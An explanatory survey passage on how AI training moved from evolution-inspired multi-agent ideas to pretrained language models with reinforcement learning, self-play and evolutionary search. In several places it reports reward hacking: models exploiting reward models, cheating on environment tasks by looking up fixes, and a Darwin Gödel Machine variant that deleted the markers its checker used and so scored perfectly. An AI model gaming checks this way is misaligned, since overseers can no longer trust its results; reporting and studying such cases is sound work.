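Both estimates count only the computation inside nervous systems, so simulating the world around the animals would add to the total. They also assume that engineers would repeat all of evolution's search, including the wasted parts, and Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate how much of that waste a designed process would avoid. The estimates could also be too low because the evolution of human intelligence may have required luck, in which case one full rerun might not be enough. Cotra gave the evolution-based estimate only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and relied mostly on estimates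 based on the size of the brain.

These numbers make a literal rerun of evolution infeasible for the foreseeable future, but they are weaker evidence against the programme researchers actually pursued. Its agents learned by RL within their own lifetimes, which can be much faster than selection across generations, and nobody proposed simulating every insect. This leaves no good estimate of how much compute the programme would have needed. The amount would presumably have been between what hide-and-seek used and 10^41 operations, a range far too wide to plan around.

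### Borrowing from evolution and culture

Pretraining avoids most of that work by starting from the results. Evolution produced human brains, and people then spent thousands of years working things out and writing some of them down. A network that learns to predict their writing picks up part of what they found without repeating the search. Human text thus gives language models much of the accumulated culture that Leibo and colleagues had not known how to recreate among competing agents.

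Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He told Patel that it is the practical way, with present technology, to give a network enough built-in ability for RL to work on. He thinks people who want AI to learn from nothing, as animals supposedly do, are wrong about animals. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which is too soon to have learned it by trial and error, so most of that ability must come from evolution.

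Patel objected that evolution and pretraining provide different things. The human genome contains at most about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore supply something closer to a learning algorithm, which each person uses to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining puts knowledge directly into the network's weights.

Karpathy accepted much of this. He replied that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and develops general procedures, such as those behind in-context learning. He considers the procedures more valuable, and thinks the knowledge may even do harm, because models rely on it too much and struggle with anything unlike the internet. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". His more practical answer to the comparison was that he doesn't know how to run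 evolution, whereas imitating internet documents works.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* supports Patel's side of the argument. It compares evolution to engineers, the genome to the training code they write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. On this analogy, pretraining corresponds to growing up, but it looks far less efficient. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads the equivalent of about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

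Someone who agrees with Karpathy can answer that the child's brain came with a billion years of preparation, so the model needs the extra text to catch up. If that were the whole explanation, a model should learn quickly after pretraining, but Patel argues that it doesn't. For each new professional skill, developers still pay hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then practises each task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated adult can usually learn such a skill from one teacher. Pretraining seems to have captured a great deal of what people know, but much less of whatever lets them learn so quickly, which Clune and others had hoped an evolutionary process would discover.

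## Reinforcement learning on top of language models, 2022 to 2026

A pretrained model can often earn a first reward on a hard task within a few attempts, because it has what Yao called the priors. From 2022 onwards, developers used this advantage to return to RL, first to make language models more helpful and later to improve their reasoning.

In 2022 OpenAI used RL to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then took the same approach with ChatGPT. People chose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. RL then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, RL from human feedback, works well for qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness. But a reward model only approximates people's judgement, and with enough training a language model finds answers that score higher than they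 should. This is a form of reward hacking, earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this problem with a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model rather than by people. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of RL.

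### Training on answers that a program can check

Training with a verifiable reward needs no reward model, because a program can check whether a final answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Barber and Denain, who surveyed the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, trace the current wave of such training to OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published much more about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained with verifiable rewards, starting from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base.

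Each training step had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first and its final answer last.
2. A program scored the answers. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Keeping to the required format also earned a reward.
3. The system compared each answer's reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same question.
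4. It adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The third part gives each answer an *advantage*, A. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Useful questions are therefore neither too easy nor too hard, which was also the rule for choosing tasks in POET and XLand.

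The update then changes the weights θ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here ρ is the probability of an answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. If ε were 0.2, raising the probability of a good answer by more than 20 per cent would not increase J any further, which prevents sudden changes. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a simplified form of PPO, which trained OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate of how much reward to expect, instead of the second network that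 PPO uses.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition for strong school students. Over 10,400 training steps, its average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7 per cent, far above the average for human competitors. The model also wrote much longer answers, checked its work more often and tried alternative methods more often, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

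The name "Zero" recalls AlphaGo Zero, and DeepSeek left out human examples of reasoning for a similar reason, thinking they might limit what the model would discover. But R1-Zero began as a pretrained base model that could already solve about one AIME question in six, so it earned rewards from the start. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and alternated RL with supervised training.

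R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, so the training signal contained very little information for such a large improvement. This suggests that the base model already had much of what it needed.

### Whether the base model already had the answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this suspicion directly. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

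$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After training, it solves A in 80 per cent of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5.5 to 40 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, if one success is enough, the base model averages about 96 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent.

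Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. These results are for a model with 7 billion weights on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| RL training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

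In a comparison on the AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RL training, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. The researchers concluded that RL had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had not added new ones. Training on answers written by a stronger model did add new solutions.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number despite bad reasoning. To check this, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

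Yue and colleagues' explanation is that RL on text, unlike AlphaGo Zero, needs a pretrained model to find any reward, but almost anything unlike what that model already writes is nonsense and earns nothing. Training therefore keeps returning to familiar kinds of answer. To address this, they suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment.

Their evidence is limited to models with at most 32 billion weights, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on the same 821 problems, three scored slightly above the base model with 256 attempts per problem, so RL doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

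Some researchers reply that improving old skills can produce new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it will succeed 12 per cent of the time. Training has then made the problem solvable in practice, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

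Others blame the way developers train models. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model became able to solve some problems that it previously couldn't solve within 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, which offset the gain. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks, while updates on easier problems could lower it. On this account, the model ends up solving a narrower range of problems because training continues on problems it can already solve.

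By late 2026, researchers had moved from asking whether RL adds abilities to asking when it does. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) tries to reconcile Yue's findings with those of ProRL, which found that longer training kept the trained model ahead. Its theorem states that the base model must overtake the trained model if training weakens performance across a range of very hard problems, but need not otherwise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) says that RL helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer appears less often. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue's original position. It found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how the model represented arithmetic errors internally.

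The evidence best fits the tentative consensus described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that RL mostly improves selection on tasks the base model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

For most users, though, the single-attempt score matters more. A correct answer among 256 is useful only if something, such as a set of software tests, can identify it. The loss of rarer solutions matters more for systems that search through many attempts, and for research, where an unusual answer may be valuable. These studies also don't show what happens at the largest scale. The leading American laboratories don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

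### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems on something much closer to the multi-agent programme's original goal. A player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. XLand and AdA were attempts to train agents for this kind of situation.

People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the foundation's unpublished games, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between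 moves.

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. One setting let a model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories to fit in its input. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

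ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both approaches. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that OpenAI designed for retaining reasoning and compressing history. These are Astra's scores at three settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
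|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to the higher figure because it depended on OpenAI's own software. The foundation thinks a future AGI should succeed on the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But remembering earlier moves is legitimate, since human players do it and AdA relied on it to improve between attempts. The 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models, while the 99.9 per cent is better evidence of what Astra can do with a working memory.

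With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves it planned. With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

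This is a striking success for a pretrained model, on tasks more varied than those in AdA's world of cubes and pyramids. It doesn't show how much RL contributed, because OpenAI has not published a version of Astra without it. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, since some of the benchmark's games are public. The foundation stresses that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games also leave out most of what the programme's researchers thought would produce intelligence, including rivals that learn and a body to control.

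### Buying and building environments

Once a model can earn rewards on many tasks, its developer needs a supply of them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell to them. A typical product is a copy of a website or office program, with a set of tasks and an automatic grader. In a copy of Airbnb, for instance, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. OpenAI's Universe had much the same aim in 2016, but agents built on language models can now read the text on the page.

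The interviews and other reports that Barber and Denain cite suggest these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 |

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may be much lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use. It expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave Anthropic below $500 million. Computing costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI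 would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

Much of the work goes into stopping models from cheating. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the same code. Graders need many rounds of correction before a high score reliably means that the model did the task. The tasks also need the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. Companies can usually find experts to write tasks, but they struggle to manage the experts and check their work. One researcher worried that contractors were getting language models to write the tasks.

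The "problem problem", the old shortage of environments, has in a sense returned, and the laboratories are now paying people to build environments by the thousand. Barber and Denain describe something close to the bottleneck that Ngo predicted in 2020. At their prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, not counting the cost of the software copies. In XLand, by contrast, a program generated the 3.4 million tasks that each final agent trained on.

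The shortage is less severe than it was for agents that learned from scratch. Pretraining has already taught a model what a spreadsheet is, so its environments need only improve skills it partly has. Ordinary office work also supplies plenty of ideas for tasks, and the expensive part is often checking the result. But laboratories would need far fewer environments if skills transferred easily between tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve a model's other abilities less, which may be why customers increasingly want tasks that resemble particular jobs.

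## Self-play and evolutionary search with language models, 2023 to 2026

Self-play and evolutionary search had attracted multi-agent researchers years earlier because the methods might generate training tasks that people wouldn't have to write. From 2023, researchers rebuilt both methods on pretrained language models.

### Games against a copy

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model gets better at mathematics by playing simple two-player games against itself. The games were text versions of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides, and its instructions tell it which side it is on. At each turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move. A win earns +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and RL makes the winning side's responses more likely.

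Some sides have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in noughts and crosses. The system therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each side of each game, and compares each new result R with that average:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R \qquad\qquad A = R - b$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the advantage used in training. If the first player's average is 0.4, a win counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. For the second player, whose average is −0.4, a win counts for 1.4. Without this correction, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing and its test scores fell, which the researchers call "thinking collapse".

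These are average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The middle column comes from models that copied 25,000 games played by a larger model:

| Model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
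| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training helped more when the opponent improved along with the model. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its benchmark scores levelled off once it had found strategies that beat that opponent. Training against random moves didn't improve the scores at all. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games and its scores continued to rise.

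It is less clear that the games taught the model to reason. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a random player did, at both noughts and crosses and poker. A model that does worse than random play is probably breaking the rules or garbling its answers, and almost any RL would fix that. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the model's average to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. The two models in the table that had already received further training gained 2 points or less. These results suggest that self-play mostly brought out abilities already learned in pretraining.

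A larger experiment points the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had one language model write new games and a second one program each game again from its description. They rejected any game for which the two versions disagreed about who had won. This gave them 26 new games, and 29 families of games once they added the original three. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two stages and tested it on 13 benchmarks:

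| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Copying a larger model's self-play on the three original games | 60.6 |
| Copying the same larger model on reasoning problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Copying its self-play on all the games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by the model's own self-play | 64.9 |

Having more games added only about 2 points. Copying a stronger model accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and the source of the copied reasoning hardly mattered. The model's own self-play added the other 2.4 points, a real but small gain, far less than AlphaZero's rise from random moves to the top of three games.

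### Models that set their own problems

A language model can also play against itself by setting problems and then trying to solve them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used short computer programs for this, because a computer can check the answers. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and chooses 3 as the input. The computer runs it and gets 7. This can produce three kinds of problem:

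- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given a short description and some pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

The model earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for setting good problems, which depends on r̄, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

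$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six of eight earns 0.25. Impossible problems earn nothing. In a purely competitive game they would be the best choice, because the setter would win whenever the solver failed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on poker and Diplomacy, has pointed out that less competitive rewards can be exploited too. In his example, relayed by the investment firm Amplify Partners, a teacher who earns most when the student is right half the time can toss a coin and ask which side it landed on. Absolute Zero blocks this trick by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ.

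The model started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Among comparable models trained on problems that people had collected, the best scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those it trained on, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps.

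"Zero" here means no human-written problems. The model had still learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and one control suggests that this mattered a lot. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems and not to set them, its average score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. The pretrained model could already write useful exercises when asked, so training it to set them as well added little. Without that part, the method is close to ordinary training on verifiable rewards, with the model supplying the questions.

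Five months after Absolute Zero appeared, Andrej Karpathy told Patel that "there's no equivalent of self-playing LLMs" and that nobody had done it yet. He suggested having one model create ever harder problems for another to solve. Absolute Zero already did roughly that, so his claim was wrong if taken literally. But he also said he hadn't seen anything that convincingly claimed the idea. That is easier to defend, because the language-model versions had run for a few hundred steps on small models, whereas self-play in Go kept producing stronger players for weeks.

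In longer runs, models rewarded for writing practice problems have again ended up writing unhelpful ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each statement that the model hadn't yet proved, a second copy wrote a simpler, related one for the first copy, the solver, to practise on. When the second copy's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its statements became long and artificial. By the end, more than 80 per cent of them had conclusions of the form "this or that", and they no longer helped the solver.

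The remedy was a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each practice problem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The setter's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. If the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is usually 0.875. The setter then receives 0.79 for a clear problem that the guide scores at 0.9, but only 0.09 for a convoluted one scored at 0.1. With the guide, the model kept improving for 200 rounds, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually solve 7 per cent more of the statements than RL alone.

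The model also proved more of the statements than a model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because the small model trained on these statements and generated 6.3 million attempts along the way, compared with about 13,000 for the large one. People had also read the practice problems from a trial run and rewritten the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. Still, this is the best evidence so far that self-play can keep a language model improving over a long run, at least where a computer can check every answer.

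In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) attribute stability to the rule that decides which problems enter training. With a strict filter, training remained stable under every reward they tried, even one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. None of these rewards prevented collapse once the filter was removed. The guide suggests that a filter for valid problems isn't always enough, since Lean can accept a well-formed but useless statement. Both results imply that something outside the contest has to keep training from going wrong.

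Software may be the most promising area, because real programs supply plenty of material. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in existing code and then learns to repair them. Throughout training, it outperformed a version trained on human-written data. With simple instructions, the planted bugs shrank to trivial one-line changes. Unlike in Absolute Zero, continuing to train the model to plant bugs clearly helped. Training it only to repair bugs saved from an earlier run gave worse results.

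### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search has produced clearer successes, including new results. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which evolves short programs. It divides its population of programs into separate groups called islands. At each step, it shows a language model two good programs from one island and asks for a better version. An ordinary computer program scores the result, and working versions join the population. Periodically, FunSearch empties the worst islands and restarts them with programs from the best ones.

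Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The problem is to choose as many lists as possible without choosing three that form a line.

FunSearch used a language model only to write a function that gives each list a priority. A simple routine written by people then builds the set by going through the lists in order of priority and adding each one unless it would complete a line. If every list has the same priority and the routine goes through them in numerical order, it produces the 2⁸ = 256 lists made only of 0s and 1s. The largest set that mathematicians had found contained 496. One of FunSearch's functions produced a set of 512, and the function was short enough for the researchers to read and turn into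 an explicit construction. Nobody knows whether 512 is the maximum.

In evolutionary search with language models, the model replaces random mutation. Ray's Tierra flipped random bits, and most random changes to a program break it. A model trained on human code generates changes that usually run and sometimes make sense. FunSearch still needed on the order of a million proposals, so it relied heavily on selection to find good programs.

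AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models and can edit whole programs of hundreds of lines. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Saving one more multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. DeepMind also reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

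In DeepMind's tests, AlphaEvolve produced worse results without its evolutionary part, and also when it used only a smaller language model. But neither system is close to open-ended evolution, because people choose the problem and write the scorer, and the language model learns nothing from one problem that it can use on the next.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from a 2025 paper whose authors include Jeff Clune, applies the same idea to the agent's own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The 2025 system uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files. The agent studies its failures, proposes a change to its own software and makes it. The new version joins an archive if it still works.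 Better agents are more likely to become parents, but weak ones stay in the archive because they may lead to better agents later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or in which a fixed program made the changes, did worse. The agents' improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing the best.

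Those improvements changed only the software around the language model. The model's weights stayed the same, so its ability limits how far the process can go. The gains were also measured on the same benchmarks used for selection, although the changes carried over to other language models. When the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools, one version cheated by removing the markers that the checker relied on to detect such claims, and got a perfect score.

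None of these three systems involves rivals. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) brought competition back with Core War, an old programming game much like Tierra, in which programs share a memory and try to crash one another. A language model evolved each new program to beat all the earlier winners, which guards against rock-paper-scissors cycles. The programs became good against opponents in general, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour, so the arms race did not produce an ever-growing variety of programs.

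### Evolving the weights

An evolutionary algorithm can also train a neural network directly. In March 2017, three months before its "stepping stones" post, OpenAI published *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, by Tim Salimans, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues. Their method makes n copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and runs them all. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that did well:

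$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here ε_i is the noise for copy i, σ is the size of the noise, F_i is the copy's total reward and α is the step size. For example, with σ = 0.1, adding noise of +1 and −1 to a single weight of 0.50 gives two copies with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. If they score 12 and 10, the sum of F_i ε_i is 12 − 10 = 2, and dividing by nσ = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 gives 10. With α = 0.01, the weight rises by 0.10, to 0.60.

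The method was attractive for its speed. Each computer could work out the others' noise in advance, so they had to exchange only scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes. After an hour of training on Atari, the method did better than a standard RL algorithm on 23 games and worse on 28, and it needed three to ten times as much play.

For years, few people expected evolution strategies to work on large language models, because random noise in billions of weights seemed very unlikely to point in a useful direction. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful fine-tuning of all the weights in models with billions of them, using a population of only 30. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) then greatly reduced the computation needed for large populations by building the noise for each weight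 matrix from two much thinner matrices. Noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would otherwise take nearly 17 million random numbers, but two matrices of 4,096 by 1 take only 8,192.

Like other evolutionary algorithms, the method needs only a final score, which suits long tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that it came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning, but that the models lost more of their earlier abilities. 30 random copies are probably enough more because of pretraining than because of evolution. A pretrained network seems to have many better versions with similar weights, which a network with random weights does not.

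### Teams of language models

By 2026, many AI products ran several agents at once. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents to produce its claimed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But running many agents together is different from training them together, which was the aim of the multi-agent programme.

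Avalon-M1 is one of the largest published attempts at joint training. A "CEO" agent receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents use the same 120-billion-parameter model and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. Every agent gets the same advantage, based on the whole team's result, so training does not assign credit to individual agents. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool, in which training reinforces whatever roles succeed.

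Over 200 training steps in 147 environments, the teams changed how they worked. On software projects, "lead" roles rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires, and other agents read the lead's work 15 times as often as a colleague's. Agents reviewed one another's work in 67 per cent of runs, up from 40 per cent. The hide-and-seek agents had also learned to divide up their work, but the language-model agents started with a large advantage because they had already learned in pretraining what a lead engineer does.

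Teams of up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Using a team raised the score on a test of advanced mathematical proofs from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent, but lowered it from 48.3 to 41.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

Much of the team's gain came from using more computation. A single agent that wrote as many tokens as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight agents that worked separately, with a ninth run of the model picking the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team's main advantage was speed, since it finished in about a third of the time taken by the single agent that wrote as much. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents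 whose weights stay fixed.

These tests compare ways of running a model after training. To find out whether training in teams produces skills that individual training does not, researchers would have to train the same base model both ways, on the same tasks and with the same amount of compute. The closest comparison is between Avalon-M1 and Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model without teams. Avalon-M1 scored higher on every benchmark when each model used its best set-up, but the two also differed in their training tasks and methods.

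Avalon-M1's agents also cooperate and never compete. The best evidence for competition is still SPIRAL's comparison with fixed opponents, which shows that models learn more from an opponent that improves than from one that stays the same. SPIRAL's models carried over the habits of working through cases, calculating expected values and spotting patterns from games to mathematics. All three habits are common in human text, and models trained only on mathematics problems use them too.

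## Which paths researchers consider likely, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 few people in the field doubted that capable systems would learn partly by trial and error. They disagreed about what a system should know before that learning starts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train models on human text first and add RL afterwards. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two of the best-known researchers in RL, have each helped to found a company that plans to train systems without human text. Other researchers would keep pretrained models but think they need something more, such as a society of agents to learn in. Another group builds "world models", which learn mostly from video and action.

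### Pretrained models with more reinforcement learning

The large laboratories intend to keep scaling up their models and to give them more of the research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The plan can succeed even if today's methods aren't sufficient. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview in the online AI publication Transformer, some people expect AGI to need a new approach but don't think humans will have to find it.

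Despite their spending, the laboratories are also unsure that existing techniques will be enough to reach AGI. The publication Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis saying that these techniques might get there "with some innovation", and that there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to study new architectures.

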